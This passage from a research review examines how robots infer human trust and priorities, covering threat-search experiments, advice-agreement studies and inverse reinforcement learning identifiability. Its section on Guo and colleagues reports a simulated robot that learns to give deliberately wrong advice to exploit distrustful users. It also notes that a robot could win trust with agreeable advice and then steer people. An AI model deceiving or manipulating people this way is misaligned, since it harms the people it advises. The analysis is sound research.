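Each participant completed one mission with each robot, in an order balanced across participants. In the pilot, the robots began without information about people's priorities, so the learners started from a uniform distribution, which also set the weight of the robots that did not adapt. The 12 participants trusted the adaptive learner most. The three robots differed in their scores on a trust questionnaire given after each mission (F(2, 22) = 11.962, p < 0.001), average trust during the mission (F(2, 22)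 = 4.968, p = 0.017), trust at the end (F(2, 22) = 7.455, p = 0.003), and how often participants followed their advice (F(2, 22) = 13.732, p < 0.001). In pairwise comparisons, the adaptive learner scored higher than the non-learner on all four measures. It scored clearly higher than the non-adaptive learner only on the questionnaire (p = 0.014) and the number of agreements (p = 0.009).

Bhat and Shi's second experiment used the same uniform start with 24 participants. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

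| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 (0.20) | 0.45 (0.22) | 0.65 (0.20) | F(2, 46) = 14.161, p < 0.001 |
| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.33 (0.30) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.64 (0.30) | F(2, 46) = 12.736, p < 0.001 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 34.51 (19.79) | 34.97 (17.41) | 60.57 (23.71) | F(1.586, 36.473) = 16.3, p < 0.001 |
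| Agreements (out of 40) | 28.17 (5.49) | 28.67 (4.65) | 35.62 (2.93) | F(1.584, 36.435) = 25.829, p < 0.001 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 2.16 (1.22) | 2.38 (1.16) | 3.58 (1.32) | F(2, 46) = 13.691, p < 0.001 |
| Workload | 38.18 (13.79) | 39.82 (14.94) | 31.13 (10.64) | F(2, 46) = 10.872, p < 0.001 |
| Performance | 45.86 (16.20) | 49.11 (14.25) | 51.60 (18.68) | not significant |

The adaptive learner beat each of the other robots on all three measures of trust, on agreements and on intention to rely (p ≤ 0.004 in every comparison). Participants also felt less frustrated with it and thought they had performed better, but their actual performance did not differ significantly. The article prints the workload statistic as 10872, presumably with a decimal point missing.

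The non-adaptive learner had the same chance to learn each person's weight, but its results are almost identical to the non-learner's. Learning a person's priorities seems to have helped only when the robot acted on them.

In the other experiment, with 30 participants, the robots started from an informed estimate. To get it, the researchers ran their inference on the choices of 45 people who had each searched 100 houses in an earlier experiment, reported in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). This gave an average distribution of weights that leaned towards saving health.

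| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 (0.16) | 0.71 (0.20) | 0.72 (0.14) | F(2, 58) = 0.308, p = 0.736 |
| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.81 (0.18) | 0.76 (0.21) | 0.76 (0.16) | F(2, 58) = 1.192, p = 0.311 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.20 (14.80) | 71.09 (23.17) | 68.28 (17.4) | F(2, 58) = 1.550, p = 0.221 |
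| Agreements (out of 40) | 36.03 (3.72) | 35.27 (4.68) | 36.00 (2.60) | F(2, 58) = 0.755, p = 0.475 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 4.34 (1.01) | 4.10 (1.35) | 3.70 (1.27) | p = 0.031 |
| Workload | 36.87 (18.04) | 34.45 (17.02) | 39.03 (16.85) | F(2, 58) = 2.634, p = 0.089 |
| Performance | 61.47 (18.12) | 60.25 (17.03) | 55.83 (20.39) | F(2, 58) = 2.067, p = 0.136 |

Adapting to the individual no longer helped. The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adaptations may have made the robot seem unpredictable. They attribute the other results to a good starting estimate, which left the adaptive robot little to improve.

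This explanation is plausible, but it also changes how to interpret the second experiment. A robot given only the average priorities of earlier participants earned at least as much trust as one that adapted to each participant. When the robots started from a uniform distribution, the adaptive one may have benefited mostly from learning that students in this game are careful, and much less from learning how careful a particular student was. The two experiments used different people, so comparing trust between them is only suggestive.

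The evidence also comes from fewer people than it appears to, because some of the publications share participants. The user study in the chapter by Bhat and colleagues is the second experiment reported again, with the same 24 people. The pilot's 12 participants may also be among those 24, since the pilot used the same set-up and the article on it says that data collection was continuing.

### Shared priorities or agreeable advice?

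Before every mission, participants moved a slider to show how important health was to them compared with time, which gave Bhat and Shi an independent measure of each person's priorities. They used these answers as weights when scoring performance, but they do not report whether the inferred weights matched the slider answers. Their claim that the informed estimate is accurate therefore depends on the similarity between the two groups of participants and on the same inference method whose accuracy is in question.

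Bhat and colleagues' explanation of the benefits does not require the inferred reward to be right. Participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and they behaved much the same way with all three robots. Only the adaptive learner's advice matched what they were going to do anyway, and the researchers suggest that this agreement raised trust and reduced workload.

A simpler program could have agreed just as often. If someone used protection whenever the threat level exceeded 25%, the program could learn that threshold and advise her accordingly, without inferring what she cared about. The two programs would give different advice if the vehicle became slower. For someone with a weight of 0.8, the threshold is 25% when the penalty for delay is 10 and 50% when it is 20. A program that had inferred her reward would change its advice as soon as the penalty doubled, but one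 that had learned only her threshold would not. If people's choices changed as the inferred reward predicted, that would be good evidence for it.

Several experiments have separated agreement from the quality of advice. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. Participants answered, heard a recorded adviser's opinion, and answered again. Some advisers were right about 80% of the time and others about 60%. At each accuracy level, one adviser agreed with the participant's first answer 80% of the time and another 60%. People who never learned the right answers trusted advisers who agreed with them more (F(1, 22) = 18.91, p < 0.001), and the advisers' accuracy made no difference. Those who heard a tone after each wrong final answer trusted accurate advisers more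 (F(1, 22) = 21.36, p < 0.001), but agreement also affected their trust (F(1, 22) = 5.62, p = 0.02).

It is reasonable for a person to judge an adviser by how often they agree when she has nothing better to go on. Suppose she answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the adviser's errors are independent of hers. They will agree on 62% of questions if the adviser is right 80% of the time, and on 54% if the adviser is right 60% of the time. This method fails when the adviser makes the same mistakes she does.

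These advisers had human faces and voices, but people also use agreement to judge machines. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) had people predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again. On 20 questions that people tend to answer confidently, a model matched most people's answer 40, 70 or 100% of the time. When participants didn't know the model's accuracy, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them more. Once they learned its overall accuracy, the effect of agreement largely disappeared.

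Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found little effect of agreement even without feedback. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, with the help of an algorithm that at first agreed with them on nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. In the next set of cases, this earlier agreement made almost no difference to how often they went along with the algorithm. The researchers also paid some participants twice as much for correctly predicting a rearrest as for correctly predicting none, and others the reverse, but found no evidence that this affected the predictions. This is a problem for any method that infers people's rewards from their choices, because changing the reward apparently did not change the choices.

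In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose between three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's party or prepare for work. Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour (40% of choices). This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. The researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have favoured the other option. Still, the design shows why agreement on a decision is weak evidence of shared priorities, since an adviser can reach the same decision for reasons the person rejects.

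To judge the robot's priorities, participants in the threat search had to compare its advice with what they would have done, so agreement was their best evidence. They also saw after every site whether there had been a gunman, which should have limited the effect of agreement, but from this they could learn only whether the robot had been right about the danger. If the chance of a gunman was 30% and the site turned out to be empty, a participant still could not tell from the result whether the added safety had been worth 15 seconds.

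The experiments therefore support the conclusion that a robot can use this kind of inference to give advice that people find more acceptable than advice based on an arbitrary weight. They do not establish that the inferred weight is what the person cares about. They also did not compare the adaptive learner with a robot that asks for the participant's decision first and repeats it back at 36 of the 40 sites. If people trusted that robot as much, agreement alone could explain the result.

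### A robot that profits from distrust

Bhat and colleagues chose their rule partly because of earlier results with a different one. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a similar search of 15 sites, in which the robot advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They considered two kinds of people, who both follow the advice with probability t. Otherwise, a "disuse" person makes her own decision, putting on the gear with a probability equal to the threat level in an earlier intelligence report, while a "reverse psychology" person does the opposite of what the robot advises.

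If the robot plans for a person of the second kind and its reward depends only on the mission, it learns to exploit distrust by giving bad advice. When a threat is practically certain, the person in the simulation loses 61 points with the gear on and 110 without it. If her trust is one third, advising her to wear the gear leads to an average loss of 61/3 + 2 × 110/3, or about 94. Advising her not to wear it leads to a lower average loss of 110/3 + 2 × 61/3, or about 77.

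Bad advice also lowers her trust, which makes her more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises next and makes the robot's strategy more effective. For this robot, a trust of 0.1 is about as useful as a trust of 0.9, and a trust of 0.5 is worst because its advice then doesn't influence what she does. Failures count twice as much as successes in the simulation, so from 0.5 the robot can lose her trust faster than it can gain it, and its best policy there leans towards deception.

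Guo and colleagues then ran each combination of person and robot 10,000 times. The table shows the results for a robot with accurate sensors and an initial trust of 0.33. The last column shows the results with an added bonus for advice that raises trust, and this bonus shrinks as the mission goes on.

| Actual person | Person the robot plans for | Average mission reward | Final trust | Mission reward with trust bonus |
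|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 | −713 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −809 | 0.22 | −763 |
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 | −833 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −878 | 0.48 | −877 |

Planning for the wrong kind of person lowers the mission reward by about 100 points, whichever kind the robot wrongly assumes. When the robot deceives someone who makes her own decisions, it gives up the chance to tell her what its sensors have found, and its bad advice does harm whenever she follows it. Better sensors don't help in this case, where the mission reward was −803 with poor sensors and −809 with good ones. When initial trust was 0.67, the wrong assumption lowered the reward by only 3 to 16 points, because the two kinds of people behave differently only when they don't follow the advice.

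The robot could not discover its mistake by monitoring trust, because trust in the simulation depends only on whether the advice matched the threat, so final trust is the same for both kinds of people. The robot can tell them apart only by what they do when they reject the advice. With two options, a single rejection looks the same for both kinds, so this takes many trials.

The trust bonus makes the robot give honest advice for most of the mission, although it may still deceive a distrustful person at the last site. The bonus reduces the damage when the robot wrongly plans for reverse psychology, but makes the result worse when that assumption is correct. It changes the robot's objective without correcting its mistaken model of the person. Bhat and colleagues used the same combination of reverse psychology and a trust bonus in their 2022 experiment, and called for other models of behaviour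 and for inverse reinforcement learning.

Their later rule removes the reason for this kind of deception. The person chooses the robot's preferred option with probability t + (1 − t)·q if the robot recommends it, and with probability (1 − t)·q if the robot recommends the other option. Honest advice therefore raises the probability by t, which is never negative, and the robot gains nothing from being distrusted. Bhat and colleagues limit this claim to robots and people with the same priorities. A robot with different priorities could still give a person the advice she likes until she trusts it, and then steer her towards the options it prefers.

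### When the assumed person is the wrong one

The averages from the two experiments with 54 participants count against the reverse psychology rule, which predicts that people follow advice as often as they trust it. Participants' trust in the non-learner averaged 0.42, but they followed its advice 70% of the time. In all six combinations of robot and experiment, agreement was 17 to 28 percentage points higher than average trust. This comparison treats the slider as a probability, which participants may not have intended. The newer rule is consistent with these averages, but this is weak evidence for it because the rule allows any rate of agreement between t and 100%.

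The choice rule also determines what the robot infers. In the worked example, a person rejected protection, and the probability that her weight was 0.9 fell from 0.5 to 0.14. If she was using reverse psychology, she would have rejected the advice with probability 1 − t whatever she cared about, so her choice contains no information about her priorities and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. The adaptive robot would instead mistake her contrariness for a preference, infer that she was in a hurry, and start advising her to go in unprotected. She would probably then do the opposite and use protection, and the robot would shift back towards inferring that she was careful.

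The robot can also make the opposite mistake, learning in the right direction but much too slowly. Bhat and colleagues report that participants behaved similarly with every robot, which suggests that many of them decided for themselves and only noticed whether the advice agreed. For such people, t in the choice rule should be close to 0, even if they rate their trust at 0.6. An acceptance should then raise the probability of the higher weight to 0.93, but the robot raises it only to 0.60.

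The inference also depends on κ, which Bhat and colleagues set at 1 in their simulations. In the worked example, a single rejection lowers the probability of the higher weight to 0.03 when κ is 1, compared with 0.14 when κ is 0.5. If the person is more erratic than the robot assumes, the robot can mistake one slip for a settled preference for speed.

Even a person who follows the rule exactly may change the weight she gives to health during a mission. With two minutes left and several sites to search, she might go in unprotected where she would have been careful earlier. The robot would take this as evidence that she had never cared much about health, and would attribute her earlier caution to trust in its advice. Bhat says in *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (University of Michigan, 2024) that the next step is to drop the assumption of constant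 preferences.

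## What choices alone cannot reveal

The robots in the threat search observed 40 choices per mission, and longer missions would have made their estimates more precise. But more choices cannot show which of two combinations of reward, belief, trust and rationality is right if both predict the same behaviour in every situation the observer sees.

### One policy, many rewards

Ng and Russell's argument starts from an observer who knows the person's whole policy and knows that it is optimal. Suppose the reward R depends only on the state, and call whatever the policy does "action 1". The value V of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows:

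V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

P₁ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and I is the identity matrix. The lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the next step. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to more valuable states on average, that is, when P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a. Combining the two gives

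(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The observer knows everything in this expression except R, so each alternative action in each state gives one linear inequality in R. These inequalities rule out many rewards but always leave more than one. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all. Multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding a constant to it gives another solution, as does adding two solutions together.

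Multiplying a reward or adding a constant doesn't change what the person prefers. Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose the customs officer will have a short queue at the next parcel if she accepts the software's marking and a long one if she decides alone. Officer A cares only about accuracy, so she gets 0.8 for accepting and 0.6 for deciding alone. Officer B dislikes the software and likes short queues. She gets −0.1 for accepting, 0.6 for deciding alone, and an extra 1 for every parcel she starts with a short queue. If γ is 0.9, accepting is worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 to her. Both officers therefore value accepting 0.2 more than deciding alone, and at κ = 5 both accept 73% of the time.

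If a second lane opens and always keeps the queue short, officer A still accepts 73% of the time. Officer B now gets her bonus whatever she does, so she compares −0.1 for accepting with 0.6 for not accepting, and accepts only 3% of the time.

The two rewards belong to a family described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a review that compares IRL with the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. If h is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding γ times the expected h of the next state to the reward and subtracting the h of the current state leaves behaviour unchanged. Officer B's reward is officer A's with h = −1 for a short queue and 0 for a long one. The two rewards are equivalent only while actions have the same effects, so the second lane breaks the equivalence.

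To choose among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* recommends the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Nothing in the data favours that reward over the others. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, represents the uncertainty explicitly but can't reduce this part of it. Officers A and B make the same choices with the same probabilities, so their choices never change the prior odds between them.

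A port manager who only wants to automate the officer's current job can ignore the ambiguity. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that a program can match an expert's performance without recovering the true reward. But the ambiguity matters if the manager wants to predict what the officer will do when the second lane opens.

The manager could find out by opening the lane for a day. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that an observer can determine a noisily rational person's reward, up to a constant, by watching the person act on it in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. This is the best answer to Ng and Russell's problem, but it assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices.

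### Irrationality as a second unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split a person into a reward and a "planner", a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so there is nothing more to learn by watching, and ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced it.

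Any reward could have produced the person's choices, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy. Seeing the person in more environments doesn't help, because such a planner can return whatever she does there too. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and colleagues about what this means for a machine that tries to help. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward it cannot rule out is at least half the worst possible loss.

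A natural reply is that a planner that ignores its input is a silly explanation, and that an observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. They show that three silly explanations do very well on this measure. For an officer who accepts every marking, they are:

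| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Accepts every marking, whatever the reward |
| 1 for accepting, 0 for deciding alone | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for accepting, 0 for deciding alone | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy and takes only a short instruction, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table takes only a few short instructions to build from the policy, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the sign of a reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes very little code, so a person's true reward is hardly simpler than its opposite. But a pair that agrees with human judgement about which actions are mistakes has to be more complex, because it must specify each bias and its strength. For example,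 irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the pair would have to account for that difference.

The last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and that individuals change their minds about it, so the policy alone cannot determine what is irrational. But the third step does not depend on this conjecture, and is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

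One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a suitable language, the right pair could be a single symbol and all the others very long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. Anyone who designed a language to favour the right pair would have to know the right pair already. One proposal is to count running time as well as length, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this makes little difference. Another is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs in the table but allows mixtures of them, in which one pair covers some states and a different pair covers the rest.

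Their own answer is that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are plausible. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. Studies of reliance use them too. In the threat search, Bhat and colleagues kept the health weight between 0 and 1, which rules out participants who want to lose health. κ was positive, which rules out participants who systematically choose what they like least. Few people would object to either assumption, but the assumption that people choose by one particular formula is much more specific and needs its own evidence.

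Armstrong and Mindermann also consider observing how a person reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and think, based on his confidence, that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice acts rationally in both cases. An observer who could see which estimate she used would know what she wanted, provided it was clear what the symbols in her reasoning stood for. Watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would also help, because her beliefs would not be in doubt.

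### Three people who accept 80% of the advice

The same problem arises with trust, on a smaller scale. Under the choice rule from the threat search, a person accepts advice with probability t + (1 − t)q, where t is her trust and q is the probability that she would choose the advised action without the advice.

Suppose the chance of a gunman is 50% at every site, the robot always advises protection, and the person accepts 80% of the time. Any trust level t between 0 and 0.8 fits this acceptance rate if q = (0.8 − t)/(1 − t). The table shows three such pairs of t and q, with the health weight each implies when κ is 1 and an injury and a delay both carry a penalty of 10.

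| Trust (t) | Chance of using protection unaided (q) | Health weight | Accepts advice to use protection | Accepts advice to go in without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 (approximately) | 0.3 or less | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 80% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 80% | 20% |

If the robot broke down, the first person would almost never use protection, the second would use it at 24 of 40 sites and the third at 32. But their responses to this advice do not distinguish them, however many sites they search.

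The last column shows the remedy. Suppose the robot advises protection at some sites and advises against it at others that are otherwise alike. The two acceptance rates are

A = t + (1 − t)q

B = t + (1 − t)(1 − q)

Adding them removes q and leaves A + B = 1 + t. Trust is therefore A + B − 1, and q is (1 − B)/(2 − A − B). For the second person, trust is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and q is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

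Because 1 − B is how often she uses protection when the robot advises against it, trust is also the difference between A and 1 − B, which is the effect of the advice on how often she uses protection. The second person uses protection 80% of the time when the robot recommends it and 30% of the time when the robot advises against it. Measuring this effect takes a fair amount of data. If her choices are independent, the 95% margin of error on her trust is about 0.27 with 20 sites for each kind of advice and about 0.12 with 100 sites for each.

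Experimenters also have to choose the threat level carefully, because participants who see what was inside each site will lose trust during the experiment when advice looks wrong in hindsight. With a 50% chance of a gunman, advice to use protection and advice to go without it look wrong equally often. With a 10% chance, advice to use protection would look wrong nine times out of ten, so trust would depend on which advice the participant had received most.

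The calculation is also reliable only if the choice rule is right. Suppose nobody accepts advice outright, and a recommendation instead multiplies the odds of choosing the recommended action by four. Someone who would use protection half the time unaided then follows advice for or against it 80% of the time, so the formula gives a trust of 0.60. Someone who would use it 90% of the time unaided follows advice to use it 97% of the time and advice against it 31% of the time, so the formula gives 0.28. Advice changes both people's odds by the same factor, but the formula makes the second person look much less trusting.

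An experimenter can check for this by including some sites where the robot gives no advice. This provides three measurements for only two unknowns, which is enough to test the rule. The rule predicts that the second person in the table will use protection at 60% of these sites. If she uses it at 75%, either the rule is wrong or the robot's silence changes how she decides.

The formula also requires trust to be the same for both kinds of advice, but people may reasonably believe a warning more readily than an all-clear. If someone accepts warnings outright with probability t₁ and all-clears with probability t₂, then A + B − 1 equals (1 − q)t₁ + q·t₂, a weighted average of the two. With t₁ = 0.9, t₂ = 0.3 and q = 0.8, the formula gives 0.42 for trust. It also gives 97% for her unaided use of protection when the true figure is 80%, so the observer would overestimate how much she cares about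 her health. Data from sites without advice solve this problem too, because the observer can measure q there directly and then use one equation to find each kind of trust. But the same data can't then also test the rule.

### Caring more or choosing more precisely

Even an observer who knows q exactly cannot recover the reward from choices unless something fixes its scale. Under noisy rationality, choices depend only on κ multiplied by the gap between rewards, so doubling every reward and halving κ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Rawat and Rust's choice formula has the same property because it divides each action's value by the amount of noise. The observer therefore cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully.

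In the threat search, the two weights add up to 1, which sets the scale. But if every site has the same threat level, a person's choices still can't determine both the weights and κ. For example, a person who uses protection 80% of the time when deciding unaided, with d, the chance of a gunman, at 0.5, could have a health weight of 0.76 with κ = 1, 0.85 with κ = 0.5, or 1 with κ = 0.28.

Varying the threat separates them. The log-odds of using protection are

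10κw·d − 10κ(1 − w)

which is a straight line when plotted against d. Its slope is 10κw and its intercept is −10κ(1 − w), so two threat levels are enough to find both κ and w. Suppose the person uses protection 50% of the time when d is 0.25 and 80% of the time when it is 0.5. She is indifferent at 0.25, so (1 − w)/w = 0.25 and w is 0.8. The rise from 50% to 80% then gives κ = 0.69. The threat level at which she is indifferent reveals her weight, and how sharply her behaviour changes around it reveals κ.

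If t is also unknown but constant, the experimenter can give both kinds of advice at both threat levels. This yields four acceptance rates for three unknowns, which leaves one rate to test the model.

However, the normalisation is only a convention. Without it, the data determine only κ times the health weight and κ times the time weight. Making the weights add up to 1 assumes that all participants care the same amount in total, so a participant who takes the game more seriously will appear more rational. The weight also depends on the units. If the researchers had set the penalty for an injury at 20 instead of 10, the same choices would have given w = 0.67 and κ = 0.42. The threshold of 25% would not change, so comparing thresholds between studies is safer than comparing weights.

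A constant dislike of the armoured vehicle would be even harder to detect, because it would shift the intercept and look like impatience in the model. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change how long the vehicle takes, as in experiments that vary payoffs.

### When the person is still learning

So far, the person has known what each option is worth to her, but most people who use a new machine do not. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning this. In each round, the person asks for one of several options and the robot decides which one she gets. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

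If the person already knew the values and only made random slips, the robot could give her whatever she had asked for most often, and it would make only a limited number of mistakes, however long they continued. The same strategy can fail permanently if she is still learning the values. Suppose she knows the value of one option but not the other, and asks for whichever has the better average so far. After a few unlucky results from the unknown option, she asks for the familiar one, and the robot provides it. She then learns nothing new about the other option, so she keeps asking for the familiar one, and the robot becomes more confident that she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck like this forever, even if the other option is better. Similarly, an officer may give up on good software after an early error, and a machine that treats her refusals as a preference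 would keep her from finding out that the software is good.

Learners can mislead an observer within a few choices. Chan and colleagues simulated a bandit with four options, each giving a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and tried to infer these probabilities from five choices. They compared an inference that used the correct model of the learner with one that assumed the learner was noisily optimal. The table gives the log-density that each inference assigned to the true probabilities. The prior assigned them a log-density of 0, so a negative number means the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

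| Simulated learner | Correct model | Assumed noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Chooses each option with the probability that it is best | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Favours options that could plausibly be very good | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Plans its exploration almost optimally | 0.94 | 0.20 |

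A robot then acted on its inferences for 50 rounds. With the correct model, it gained the first kind of learner an extra 2.13 points on average. When its model treated her as noisily optimal, she lost 3.95 points. Robots trained on the other four kinds of learner also made her worse off, by between 0.11 and 2.20 points, so it was not enough to know only that she was learning.

The second learner in the table does badly alone because she abandons good options after a single failure. But the robot can infer from her choices exactly what happened in the previous round. With its help, she fell short of the best option by only 3.5 points in total, almost matching the best unaided learner's 3.2. A person who learns poorly alone can therefore still make choices that are informative to a robot. All these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call for research on how real people learn.

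Unlike this robot, researchers who study reliance usually know when the automation was right. They can calculate what a delta-rule learner would believe on each trial and put that belief into the choice formula, but they must then also infer the learning rate. If a person accepts less advice after an error, her estimate of the automation's accuracy may have fallen a lot, or a high κ may have made her sensitive to a small drop. Her recovery can distinguish the two, because the learning rate alone determines how quickly her estimate rises again over a run of successes.

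Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can learn in the long run without knowing how the person learns. They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average amount she loses by not taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify a good action by copying her last one, and will lose hardly more in total than she does. But the observer may never learn anything else about her reward. For example, a person who always takes the same action may value only that action or value all of them equally, and she has no regret in either case.

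They get a better result for a person who keeps choosing by noisy rationality while her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. An observer who knows κ and fixes the total of the rewards can then recover the whole reward from her long-run choice frequencies. Suppose the officer accepts 50% of markings for her first 50 parcels, while she is learning, and 73% after that. With κ = 5, an observer who uses all her choices infers a reward gap between the two options of 0.09 after 100 parcels and 0.19 after 1,000. The true gap is 0.20, and the error from her early choices shrinks toward zero as she handles more parcels.

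The officer's persistent mistakes make this possible. If she learned perfectly and always accepted, the observer would know that she preferred accepting but not by how much. The method also works only if she tries every action, and it becomes less accurate the more rarely she takes any one of them.

Real users probably do not meet the other condition, since participants in the vessel experiments kept reacting to single outcomes even when reliability was constant. Beliefs that shift in this way add noise to a person's choices, and an observer who ignored this would usually underestimate the gap, κ or both.

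### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A model that leaves out beliefs can misrepresent them as preferences. In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2019) had 23 students pump up virtual balloons. Each pump earned 10 points, but if a balloon burst, the student lost all the points from it. Balloons were equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so the best plan was to stop at 64. Someone who followed this plan would average about 48 pumps, because half the balloons would burst first. The students, who did not know the probabilities, averaged 29.

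The researchers fitted a reward function whose features included whether earlier balloons had burst at the same point. More cautious students put more weight on the previous balloon's burst. But that burst does not affect the current payoff, so it more likely mattered as evidence of danger. If so, the fitted "reward" partly describes what the students believed. The researchers, however, interpret the result as people learning to be risk-averse. Telling participants the true probabilities of bursting would help settle the question, since a burst that mattered only as evidence should then lose its influence.

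The same confusion can arise in the threat search, even with no learning. Suppose a participant believes every threat is twice as likely as the robot reports. With w = 0.67 and κ = 0.42, she would behave exactly like someone who believes the reports and has w = 0.8 and κ = 0.69. Varying the reported threat level can't distinguish the two, because their choices match at every level.

Rawat and Rust explain the general problem by counting unknowns. When a person chooses between two actions in each of two states, her choices supply only two numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each state. The unknowns are four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor. Identifying them requires something beyond the choices, and the review describes several candidates.

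Sometimes the researcher knows the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the direction of each serve how the player thought it affected the chance of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' mistakes. For the officer, if her reward is 1 for a correct decision and κ is 5, accepting 73% of markings means she thinks the software is 20 percentage points more accurate than she is. But she might believe the software is 80% accurate and she is 60% accurate, or 90% and 70%, so the observer also needs a measure of her self-confidence.

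The opposite approach assumes that people's beliefs are correct, an assumption economists call rational expectations. The researcher estimates the true probabilities from data and infers only the reward. Rawat and Rust warn that the newer "model-free" methods, which never estimate these probabilities explicitly, implicitly make the same assumption. This assumption is a poor one for studies of trust in automation, which often investigate the difference between perceived and actual reliability.

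Even with correct beliefs and a known discount factor, the researcher has to restrict the reward. One way is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. In a study of people who read serialised fiction online, the researchers set the reward of giving up on a story at zero and measured the appeal of the next episode relative to that. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still predict the wrong response to a change. A perfect fit is easy to get because the logarithm of how often a person takes each action always works as a reward.

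Researchers can also infer a person's reward and attention cost together. Rawat and Rust describe work by Hoiles and colleagues in which a person first decides how much to find out, then chooses based on what she has learned. The researcher tests whether any combination of reward and attention cost is consistent with her choices. This allows for one kind of limited rationality, but Rawat and Rust report that there is still little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not perfect optimisers.

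The simplest way to get more data in reliance experiments is to ask participants to rate their beliefs, as Hutchinson and colleagues did for both beliefs that the officer's case requires. Putting these ratings into the choice formula leaves only the reward and κ to infer, but this works only if people act on the beliefs they report. The weaker link between perceived reliability and acceptance after a period of low reliability could mean that κ fell, that the ratings became less accurate, or that participants had stopped choosing by expected reward. Changing the payoffs while keeping reliability constant would help distinguish these explanations, because a person who chooses by expected reward should then change her choices even if her ratings stay the same.

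## Experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance

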